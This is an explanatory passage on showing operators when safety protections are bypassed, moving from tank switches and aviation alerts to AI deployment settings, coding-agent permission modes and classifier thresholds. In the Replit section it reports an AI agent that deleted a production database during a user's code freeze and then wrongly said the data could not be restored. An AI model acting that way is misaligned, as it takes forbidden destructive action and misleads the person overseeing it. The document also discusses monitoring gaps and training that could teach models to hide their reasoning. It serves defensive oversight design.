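
| Fault | Light monitoring the power supply | Test before departure | Comparison with a second ground-or-air signal |
|---|---|---|---|
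| No power, as at Detroit | Finds it | Finds it if the power is already off | Misses it |
| Relay stuck in "air", suspected at Madrid | Misses it | Finds it if the relay is already stuck | Finds it |
| Throttle switch that fails intermittently, as at Dallas | Misses it | May miss it | Misses it |

The designer should provide monitoring as well as a test, because a test checks the whole chain from the throttle to the loudspeaker at only one moment. Monitoring continues until take-off, but it can't replace the test because it covers only the faults the designer thought of.

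### The alert that came with an optional display

The alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors had never worked on most Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, even though nobody had switched it off. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft has a sensor on each side of the nose, and the alert is meant to tell pilots when the two readings differ too much.

Boeing intended the alert to be standard. It also sold an optional indicator that displayed the angle itself, but few airlines wanted it. According to a Boeing statement reproduced by ASDNews (2019), the software Boeing had received linked the alert to the indicator, so the alert worked only if an airline had chosen the indicator. DeFazio and Larsen, the members of Congress who had led the House inquiry into the aircraft, wrote that the alert was inoperable on more than 80 percent of the fleet. An airline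 that declined the indicator had no obvious reason to suspect that it was also losing the alert.

Boeing's engineers discovered the discrepancy in 2017. Boeing reviewed it, judged that it did not affect safety, and put off the correction until a software update planned for 2020, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. Boeing told the FAA only in November 2018, after a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air had crashed. An FAA official put the delay at 13 months, according to Engineering News' *Boeing did not disclose 737 MAX alert issue to FAA*.

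In that crash and a second in March 2019, which together killed 346 people, false angle-of-attack data triggered software that pushed the plane's nose down. The alert probably would not have saved either flight. It would not have told the pilots what the software was doing, and Boeing has argued that pilots have other primary instruments for flying the aircraft. But the alert could have helped earlier. Indonesia's investigators noted that the faulty sensor had also affected the Lion Air plane's previous flight, and that without the alert, the crew could not report that the sensors disagreed and technicians lacked a clue that pointed to the faulty one.

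The FAA held that its safety regulations did not require the alert, but that Boeing had to make it work on every aircraft once it was part of the approved design. The House Transportation Committee's *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA* quotes a letter from the agency's acting head saying so. In *737 MAX Updates* (2019), Boeing promised a working alert on all new MAX aircraft and a way for airlines to activate it on those already delivered.

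An "alert disabled" lamp might not have helped here, because the same software could have treated the lamp as part of the option. The reliable check is to feed two different sensor readings into every version of the product the company sells and see whether the message appears. A test on an aircraft with the indicator would have passed without showing whether the alert worked on most of the fleet, which lacked the indicator.

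### The key switch in the Triton attack

In 2017 intruders gained access to the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These computers shut the plant down when it becomes dangerous, and they are separate from the computers that run it. Security researchers named the attack Triton, after the plant's Triconex controllers, which Schneider Electric makes.

Each controller has a key switch that blocks changes to the controller's program in the "run" position and allows them in the "program" position. Staff had left the key in "program". The controllers still protected the plant in that position, so ordinary operation gave no sign that their own protection against program changes was off. The attack came to light after some controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down.

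Schneider Electric advised plants to keep the controllers in locked cabinets, to leave the key in "program" only while someone was changing the program, and to show an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the key was in that position. The alarm alerts operators who may never open the cabinet. During authorised programming the alarm is expected, so the display should treat it as a planned bypass with an end time. Someone should also check the key itself periodically, because an attacker who has altered a controller may be able to falsify what it reports.

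### Managing a bypass from start to finish

IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the process industry, covers how to handle planned bypasses of safety instrumented functions. Each function uses a sensor, a controller and a device such as a valve to act against one specific danger. The clause numbers below refer to the second edition, from 2016. Suppose a technician needs to work on a tank's high-level switch while the depot stays open.

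1. **Authorisation.** Clause 16.2 requires authorisation for every bypass and a log of their status. The request should name the exact tank and switch, the reason and the expected end. The person who approves it should first read the list of existing bypasses and faults. At Buncefield such a list would have put a gauge that stuck every week next to any switch that was out of service.

2. **Visible indication.** Under clause 11.8, an alarm or an operating procedure must alert the operator to the bypass. Clause 11.7 counts bypass status among the information that an operator's display may need to show. An automatic indication is better than a procedure, for the reasons behind the American nuclear rule on bypasses. Engineers can also "force" a signal, which means fixing its value in software, so that a sensor appears healthy whatever it measures. The display should list forced signals with the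 other bypasses.

3. **Time limit.** Clause 11.8 requires a maximum time for running the process with the protection bypassed. When the time is up, the display should sound an alarm, and any extension should need a new authorisation. Restoring the protection automatically is riskier, because it could shut down the plant or start equipment while a technician is working on it. The Competent Authority found that Tank 912 had operated from early April to 1 July 2004 with a switch that staff knew was not working. Another busy petrol tank had run without one for at least nine months.

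4. **Compensating measure.** Another safeguard has to replace the missing one, and clause 16.2 allows the process to continue only if a hazard analysis shows that the replacement reduces the risk enough. For the tank, this could mean stopping deliveries or posting someone who measures the level by hand and can close the inlet valve. Watching the gauge more closely would not be adequate if the gauge often sticks. The measure must be in place before the technician disables the switch.

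5. **Handover between shifts.** The incoming supervisor should compare the bypass log with the display and confirm who is carrying out each compensating measure. Supervisors at Buncefield tried to leave 15 minutes for handover, for which they were not paid. Their form covered only one of the three pipelines and recorded only the state at the end of the shift, so a fault that somebody had fixed for the moment could disappear from it.

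6. **Removal.** Clause 10.3.2 calls for written procedures that describe how staff control bypasses and then clear them. The technician restores the switch, and the supervisor closes the entry in the log. Closing the entry must not turn off the indication on the display. Only a reading from the switch should do that.

7. **Proof that the protection works.** A test before the last adjustment is not enough, as the lever at Buncefield showed. The technician should put the equipment in its final position, test it in a way that does not require another bypass, and then confirm the position again. The best test for the tank switch would lift the weight that the rising fuel is supposed to lift. If that is impractical, a second person should inspect the lever and padlock after the technician has finished. The compensating measure should stay in place until this check is complete.

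### What a bypass does to the safety calculation

IEC 61511 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, as the specifications for the Cambrian line did. A tank's level switch acts only rarely, when the tank is about to overflow, so its integrity level limits the average probability that it will fail when needed rather than the number of failures per hour. At integrity level 2, this probability must be between 0.1 and 1 percent, so the function prevents at least 99 of every 100 accidents that would otherwise happen.

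A function that staff bypass for 8 hours a month is off for 96 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or 1.1 percent of the time. If nothing replaces it and an emergency is equally likely at any hour, it will be off in 1.1 percent of emergencies. This exceeds the upper limit for level 2, even without counting equipment failures.

Let *b* be the fraction of time in bypass, *f* the probability that the function fails when it is switched on, and *c* the probability that the compensating measure fails. The average probability of having no protection when it is needed is then

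*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Suppose the equipment has a failure probability of 0.5 percent, well within level 2. With no compensating measure, *c* is 1 and the total is about 1.6 percent. The function then reduces the risk by a factor of about 63, compared with 200 for the equipment alone. If a person watches the tank during the bypass and fails one time in ten, the total is about 0.6 percent, and the function is back within level 2. The person does not have to be nearly as reliable as the switch, because the bypass is short.

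Assuming that emergencies are equally likely at any hour can overstate or understate the risk of bypassing the switch. The bypass adds almost no risk if staff use it only when no fuel can enter the tank, but 8 hours of bypass during start-up, when levels are unstable and operators are busy, can add more risk than 8 average hours would.

Without a compensating measure, the function in this example can be in bypass for about 44 hours a year before it exceeds the limit for level 2. At level 3, where the limit is 0.1 percent, it could be in bypass for less than 9 hours a year even with perfect equipment. One bypass that staff forget for two weeks lasts 336 hours, as long as three and a half years of the monthly bypasses. Designers can have the display total the bypass hours for each function and show them against its yearly allowance. The hours should come from the switch itself, so that they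 include bypasses nobody logged.

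## Listing the safety-relevant settings of an AI deployment

The safety-relevant settings of an AI deployment are text and flags on computers that often belong to several companies, so they can't be checked by eye like the lever on a tank's level switch. The people responsible for the deployment need a list of those settings before they can decide which to display. At the AI developers xAI and Anthropic, unnoticed changes in 2025 and 2026 altered what the models did for hours or weeks before anyone found the cause.

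### Making the inventory

The simplest way to find the settings is to follow one request through the deployment. The user's message goes to a program that adds a system prompt and a list of tools. A safety classifier may check the message before a server passes it to some version of the model. The model answers or calls a tool, which uses a credential such as a key or password to reach another computer. A log records some of these steps. At each step, the person making the list asks which values could change what happens next. Scheduled tasks and test runs need to be traced too, because they may take a different path.

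For each setting, the inventory should list the intended value, the person who decided on it, everyone who can change it, and the component that uses it. It should also list the default the setting reverts to after an update and any sign operators would see in ordinary work if the value were wrong, though most of the settings below have no such sign.

The model version affects everything else on the list, since a prompt that engineers tested with one version may work differently with the next. A program that requests a model by a general name can be switched to a new version without any change to the program itself, so the display should show the exact version that the server reports, not the name in the request.

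If the system prompt differs from the approved text, the model may follow instructions that nobody responsible has read, or the prompt may lack a prohibition that everyone assumes is there. The entry for the system prompt should cover all the standing text that reaches the model, including tool descriptions and anything the developer adds.

A safety classifier typically scores each message and blocks those above a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the classifier blocks very little even when it is on, so operators need to see the threshold as well as whether the classifier is on. The intended settings also vary between deployments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's generally released models run with classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity, such as malware development, while some evaluators and partners receive models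 with reduced safeguards. The company is also building controls to stop its own staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

The inventory needs to list the permissions attached to each credential as well as the agent's tools, because a tool meant for reading a database can also delete records if its credential allows deletion. Anthropic asks external testers to keep the API keys for its models outside the test environment, presumably so that the model cannot take them.

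Network reach determines which computers the agent can contact. If a network path is open when people believe it is closed, an exercise can become an attack on a real organisation, as happened in the misconfigured evaluations of 2026. Approval requirements determine which actions the agent must check with a person before taking. If they are looser than the supervisor believes, the agent may delete a file that the supervisor expected to be asked about.

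When logging is off, nothing looks wrong until someone needs the record, and partial monitoring is even harder to notice. Before the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews only afterward, on a sample of transcripts. A display reading "Monitoring: on" would have been accurate in both cases. The display should show what share of activity the monitor covers and how long it takes to report.

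For developers who train models, the list also includes what the scoring program can see. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the program can see the model's written reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well. That reasoning would then be less reliable evidence of what the model is trying to do.

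### Why these settings are harder to see than a switch

The developer, the cloud provider, the deploying organisation and the user may each control part of the configuration, and each may be unable to see the parts the others control. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic's prompts covered its website and mobile apps but not its API, which other companies' programs use to access the models, and they omitted the descriptions of various tools. xAI's files included text that it inserts before requests made through its API. A company that writes its own system prompt may therefore not know all the other text the model receives.

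Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, signatories should include the system prompt in a report on each model. The report records the intended setting, but readers cannot tell from it whether the developer has since changed the prompt.

A change to a prompt also leaves no physical trace, and one edit can reach every user at once. Unlike a lever, a prompt can be kept in a version-control system that records who changed each line and when. But that record covers only changes made through the system, and the stored file may differ from the text the model receives.

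### Effective configuration: a worked example

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to write software. A classifier scores each command the agent proposes from 0 (harmless) to 1 (dangerous) and blocks any that score above a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter. Real products differ.

The vendor's default threshold for the classifier is 0.50, and the company's policy forbids any threshold above 0.60. A project file sets it to 0.80 because the classifier kept blocking the security team's tests, and an engineer has set it to 0.70 for the current session. The product starts with the default, replaces it with the project file's value and then the session's value, and applies the policy last.

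| Step | Source | Value it asks for | Threshold after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vendor's default | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Project file | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Session override | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | Company policy | At most 0.60 | 0.60 |

The threshold in force is 0.60. Someone who opened the project file would expect 0.80, and the engineer would expect 0.70.

If the product applied the policy before the session override, or if the policy failed to load, the threshold would be 0.70 and the engineer would have exceeded the company's limit without knowing it. The four stored values would not change in either case, so only a readback from the running classifier would reveal the problem. Calculating the expected threshold from the files is still useful, because a difference between it and the readback shows that something went wrong in loading or combining the stored values.

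Suppose the company had approved 0.50 for this project. The display could then read:

"The classifier threshold is 0.60, and the approved value is 0.50. The project file specifies 0.80 and the session specifies 0.70, but company policy limits the threshold to 0.60. The current value was read from the classifier 4 seconds ago."

The listing should show both the session override and the project file's request for 0.80, because removing the override alone would change nothing. The project file's 0.80 would then apply, and the policy would again reduce it to 0.60.

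### The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the bot's prompt so that it would give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had circumvented the normal review, as Kachwala (2025), in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, reported for Reuters.

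Users noticed the same day because the answers were so out of place. A change that affected only questions about one medicine, for example, might have lasted far longer.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review every change. It also promised a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported a third remedy, extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

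About eight weeks later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had changed the public instructions to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Anyone could read that change, but xAI blamed a different one. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that a code update on the night of 7 July had brought back old instructions it no longer meant to use. As at Knight Capital, a change elsewhere in the software had revived something obsolete. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

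In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that some of the text xAI blamed never appeared in the history of its published prompts. xAI updated the public copy by hand. People who read it during those 16 hours saw a plausible cause of the trouble but could not find the one xAI later identified.

Publishing the prompts still let outsiders follow many changes. Willison (2025) reported an instruction for Grok to avoid searching the web for its own identity or preferences. xAI later added "even when asked" to this instruction. Willison also recommended that the public copy update automatically when xAI deployed a new prompt. Automatic updates would remove the delay, but the copy could still omit text that another part of the software added afterwards.

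A more reliable check would examine the text as the server passes it to the model. A program can calculate a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if any character in the text does, and compare it with the hash of the approved prompt. The date, the user's message and some other parts change between requests, so the program should check the fixed parts and flag any standing text that is not on the approved list. People who can edit the prompt should not be able to change the approved record. With these precautions, the check could have flagged the May and July changes on the first requests they affected.

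### Server faults that monitoring missed

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains three faults in the servers that run Claude models, which made some answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic did not report any safety consequences, but a misdirected request could also reach a server that lacks a protection.

The first began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a forthcoming feature that let the model take in much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers increased the share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. The share never exceeded 0.18 percent on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. The routing was "sticky", so if one of a user's requests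 went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too. As a result, some users received poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. The complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and the company's evaluations did not show the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine.

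With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, a tester who sent 100 independent requests would have had a 55 percent chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and would still have had to recognise a slightly worse answer. With sticky routing, the requests would also have had to come from separate sessions, since 100 messages in one conversation might all reach the same server. Counting the short requests that arrived at the long-text servers would not have required anyone to judge the quality of answers, because the correct number was zero.

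A display of settings would have helped less with the other two faults. On 25 August engineers misconfigured some servers, which then occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. If the engineers had installed the value they intended but that value was wrong, comparing the installed and intended values would have shown no difference.

The third fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. The compiler sometimes mishandled a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable next words. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until August, when engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were on. The output could have been wrong even when every setting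 matched its intended value, so finding the fault required testing the output. Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

### Changed defaults in Claude Code

The following spring, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, again complained of worse results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the product. On 4 March the company had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much the model thinks before it answers. At the high level, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen.

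When users complained, Anthropic added notices at start-up and a visible selector, but most people stayed at medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April. Some users may have stayed at medium because they preferred the faster answers, so their staying doesn't prove that they overlooked the setting. But a company that changes a default should expect most users to keep the new value, even if the display shows it clearly.

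A display can also help by showing whether each value was chosen or inherited from a default. On 3 March, "high" would have looked the same whether a user had selected it or never touched the setting, but an update to the default would normally change only the inherited value.

The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to discard Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept discarding it at every later turn, so Claude worked with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier actions. The inventory should include how much history an agent keeps if that agent can change files.

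Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing this bug because they were running an internal experiment that users did not have, and a separate change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The company has since decided that more of its staff should use the exact public version. An inventory compiled from a test copy has the same weakness, because the test copy's effective configuration may differ from the one customers use.

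### Accidental training on reasoning

Anthropic tries not to use its models' reasoning when scoring them in training, because it worries that doing so could teach them to hide that reasoning. In its August 2026 post, Anthropic disclosed that a fraction of training runs had accidentally used the reasoning in scoring. It traced this to several misconfigurations in the software behind its training environments, each of which consists of one or more tasks and the program that scores the model's attempts.

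The post does not give the size of the fraction. In a risk update that April, Anthropic had reported that scoring code had access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of the reinforcement-learning episodes, or attempts, used to train Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks involved operating graphical computer programs, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing out its reasoning.

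In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the software. Environments now have to follow an agreed specification, and each repaired one needed a new certification before Anthropic used it in training again. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments during the freeze, but that figure includes broken tasks and tasks that a model could cheat on, so it does not measure how many exposed the reasoning. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use.

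Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised the company for letting this happen more than once. CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. The critics argued that Anthropic should have changed its process after a separate, smaller error exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. They guessed that a few hours of work would have revealed the larger error and that a couple of person-weeks would have produced a fairly reliable check, though they called these estimates wild speculation. They also acknowledged that Anthropic had reported the errors openly and did not rely heavily on the reasoning in its safety case.

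One of their proposals was to inspect exactly what the scoring program received in 100 random episodes. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty, a sample of that size will almost certainly include one. But the smaller Opus 4.6 error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the sample would have had at most about a 1 percent chance of including it. A 95 percent chance would require inspecting at least about 30,000 episodes.

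Their other proposal works as a readback. A tester takes a finished episode, changes only the reasoning, and runs the scoring program again. If the score changes more than it does when the program scores the same episode twice, the reasoning is influencing it. Because the exposure comes from an environment's code, testing every environment at least once should find rare cases more efficiently than sampling episodes at random. The test can miss a program that receives the reasoning but ignores the particular change, so the program's input is worth inspecting too. Better still, the training software could remove the reasoning before sending the episode to the scoring program, so that an error in one environment could not expose it.

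### Settings a display can read and properties it cannot

The third change to Claude Code was an instruction, added to the system prompt on 16 April, to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the prompt for several weeks without seeing any decline. Later it removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for two models. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Its engineers had known the exact wording throughout, but they could not tell from the wording how the model would respond to it.

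A configuration display can show the wording of an instruction, but its interpretation depends on the model, and engineers can only estimate that from tests. The same limit applies to other entries in the inventory.

| Setting that a display can read exactly | Related property that it cannot read |
|---|---|
| Text of the system prompt | How the model will interpret it |
| Classifier threshold | What share of harmful requests will get through |
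| Permissions of a credential | Whether the agent will misuse them |
| Rule that a person must approve an action | Whether that person will read the request carefully |
| Data available to the scoring program | What the model learned from being scored on it |

A green light for "the model follows its instructions" would therefore be misleading. The display can instead show the date and result of the latest test, along with the model version, prompt and other settings that the testers used. If any of these settings changes, the result should switch to "not tested with current settings". The deploying organisation may never learn of a change made by the developer or cloud provider, so the result should also expire after a fixed period.

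## Showing supervisors what an AI system is permitted to do

A person supervising an AI agent needs to know what it may do without asking for approval. That permission can change during a session, sometimes with a single keypress. A supervisor who is wrong about it may leave an agent unattended when it won't stop for approval, or may wait for an approval request that the agent won't send.

### Permission modes in coding agents

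A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and the programmer is usually its only supervisor. These products group permissions into modes, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the six in Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most edits, commands and network requests. "Accept edits" lets it change files in the working folder without asking, and plan mode is for research and proposals. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. "Don't ask" refuses any action that would otherwise need a prompt, and "bypass permissions" skips nearly all prompts and checks. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments, where the agent cannot damage the host computer.

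In a terminal, the status bar shows the active mode throughout the session, for example "manual mode on", and Shift+Tab cycles through the modes. Bypass mode is in the cycle only if the user enabled it when starting the program. If auto mode is also in the cycle, a user switching to it passes through bypass mode first.

OpenAI's Codex has one setting for what the agent's commands can technically do and another for when the agent must ask for approval. Claude Code's modes partly combine the two. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls these settings the sandbox mode and the approval policy. *Codex CLI features* describes three choices that set both at once, called Auto, Read-only and Full Access.

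| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Looks but does not change files | Plan mode | Read-only |
| User approves most commands | Manual | "Untrusted" approval policy |
| A second model reviews risky actions | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| No routine approval | Bypass permissions | Full Access |
| How to switch | Shift+Tab | A "/permissions" command |
| Where the user sees the mode | Status bar | A "/status" command |

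Typing "/status" in Codex shows the approval policy and the folders the agent can write to, but a user who has forgotten the mode has no particular reason to type it. The footer might show the mode without a command, but OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* does not list approval mode among the items a user can put there. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI TUI Customisation*, does give a footer configuration with an "approval" item. Even if that item works, users have to choose it, and they can switch the whole footer off, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

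A third product, Cursor, had a visible indicator that users could remove by accident. Wysocki's *Cursor CLI custom statusLine replaces native footer and cannot preserve Auto-review state* reports that adding a custom status line in the July 2026 version erased the built-in footer, including the "Auto-review" label. The user could not rebuild the label because Cursor sent his script the same value in two approval modes. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, confirmed both points and described the replacement as intended but undocumented. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a custom status line gets its own row and leaves the built-in badges in place. The better rule for any customisable display is to let users add to the safety indicators but not cover them.

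### Labels that understate the agent's freedom

The two main products use "auto" differently. In Codex, Auto lets the agent work freely inside the project folder, but the agent must ask the user before going further. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier makes most of those decisions instead of the user. A programmer who switches from Codex to Claude Code could easily make a mode error by expecting a prompt that never appears. Claude Code's configuration files can also mislead users, because the value "default" there means Manual, even though new interactive sessions now start in auto.

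A correct label can also mislead. Users can write "allow rules", which approve certain commands in advance. If a rule covers every command that starts with "python", the agent can do almost anything the user can, since a Python program can delete files or send data. The status bar still shows "manual mode on". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of active terminal users in June 2026 had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, and that most of these users had rules about this broad. Auto mode ignores such rules while it is on, so it checks commands that these users' Manual mode would let through, even though its name sounds less restrictive.

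In plan mode, Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. It does not enforce that block in a terminal session where bypass is available. The agent still has an instruction not to edit, but if it tries to, the edit goes through without a prompt.

Shift+Tab, the shortcut for changing modes, leaves plan mode unless a finished plan is waiting for approval. In that case, it approves the plan.

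The settings files may not match what a running session is permitted to do. If a project's own settings file sets auto mode, Claude Code ignores the setting, and the session can start in Manual mode without an error message. Administrators can forbid auto mode for a whole organisation, but in versions before 2.1.251, a session already running in auto mode stayed in it until the session ended. Newer versions leave auto mode when the change arrives and show a notice. A useful display would therefore show what the session can currently do, such as "Manual mode, but any Python command runs without asking".

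### How often users approve requests

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. By itself, this is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. The company pointed out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back on some requests. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the approach.

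A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

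With this many testers, the 13.6 percent has a margin of error of only about two points. A larger concern is that the testers may not have behaved like programmers at work. They had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Anthropic also published the figures to justify making auto mode the default. Still, real users would have to refuse several times as often as the testers did for careful review to be the norm.

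Users' habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's API. New users gave the agent full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent, according to Blockchain News. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent. The approval figures cover interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, according to a copy of the study in The Greek Courier (2026).

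People who reach 750 sessions are unusually keen users, so part of the difference may come from who keeps using the agent. Approving each action by hand was also the default at the time, and some newcomers may not have found the other modes yet. But the two trends together suggest that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for problems and intervene when they see one. That is a reasonable way to supervise, provided they know what the agent can do before they intervene.

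### Why prompts cannot replace a standing display

An approval prompt gives some information about the mode, since it shows that the agent had to ask. But prompts appear only in the cautious modes. An agent in bypass mode, the dangerous one, looks the same as an agent in Manual mode whose actions happen to need no approval.

Suppose that in Manual mode each action has a one-in-five chance of triggering a prompt, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no prompt in ten actions is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. A user who counted ten actions without a prompt could therefore begin to suspect that the agent was not in Manual mode, but hardly anyone counts, and the agent would already have taken those ten actions.

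By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. If somebody supervises eight sessions chosen at random, the chance that at least one started in bypass is about 90 percent (1 − 0.75⁸), so the supervisor needs a list that shows the mode beside each session. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the longest sessions now run for more than forty minutes without a stop. The mode therefore also has to be on the screen when the supervisor comes back.

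One-time warnings do not keep supervisors informed of what an AI system is permitted to do. Claude Code requires users to accept responsibility the first time they start an interactive session with bypass enabled, then stores their answer and does not show the prompt in later sessions. Codex stores a similar acknowledgement for Full Access.

Answering a prompt can also change the mode. Some of Claude Code's prompts offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves one command and changes who reviews every later one. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts prompting the user again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt. In both cases, the user may think they are approving only a single command.

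People stop reading a standing display, as the airline pilots did with their mode text. The designer can make people more likely to read it by putting the agent's permissions next to the box where the user types instructions, repeating them inside each prompt, and making bypass look very different from everything else. Fewer prompts would also help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the inattention to "approval fatigue", and users are more likely to read a request carefully when it arrives twice a day than when it arrives every minute.

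### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from a user's description. After several days he declared a code freeze, telling the agent in their conversation to make no more changes without his permission. During the freeze the agent deleted the production database, which held live data on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

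The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway, and the restoration worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. Lemkin concluded that the product gave him no way to enforce a freeze.

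Lemkin intended the agent to make no changes, but no software setting corresponded to that instruction, and the agent's access still allowed it to delete the database. He had good reason to believe the freeze was in effect, because he had stated it plainly and the agent could repeat it back to him. The agent's wrong answer about restoring the data is a good reason not to treat an agent's own account as a readback. A display has to take the agent's permissions from the component that would have to refuse the action, such as the database or the sandbox.

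### Requested and enforced limits

A limit on an agent can be requested, meaning it works only if the agent follows an instruction, or enforced, meaning another component stops the action whatever the agent decides. The two kinds can be worded identically, and a supervisor cannot tell them apart by watching the agent do ordinary work.

Claude Code's auto mode falls between the two. If a user tells the agent "don't push", meaning that it should not upload code, the classifier treats this as a reason to block uploads. The classifier doesn't depend on the agent following the instruction, but it is a model and can misjudge. It also doesn't store the limit as a rule. It rereads the conversation at each check, so the limit can be lost if the program shortens a long conversation and drops the message that contained it. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a "deny rule", which blocks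 matching commands in every mode, including bypass.

A deny rule matches a command as the agent writes it, so a different command may do the same thing. For example, if a user wants an agent to leave a production database unchanged and denies one command that would modify it, another command may still do so.

| Form of the limit | What stops the agent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the conversation | Its own compliance | The agent misreads or disregards the sentence |
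| The same sentence, with a classifier | A second model's judgement | The classifier misjudges, or the sentence drops out of the conversation |
| A deny rule for a delete command | A comparison with the text of the command | The agent deletes the data with a different command |
| A credential that allows only reading | The database's refusal | Someone widens the credential, or the agent finds another |

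An accurate display for Lemkin's project would have read, "You asked for a freeze at 10:42. No setting enforces it, and the agent can delete this database." If the agent had held a read-only credential, the display could have read, "Read only. The database rejected a test write at 09:00." The times in both examples are invented. The test should use an empty table so that no data is damaged if the credential allows writes after all.

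Requested limits are still useful because they can cover things that no permission system can express, such as "keep the tone friendly", and an agent follows most of them. The display should not mark them with the same padlock icon as enforced limits.

Organisations can also prevent users from choosing dangerous settings. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI runs Codex with an administrator's file that permits only the read-only and workspace sandbox modes. Users cannot override that file, so the display can show Full Access as unavailable.

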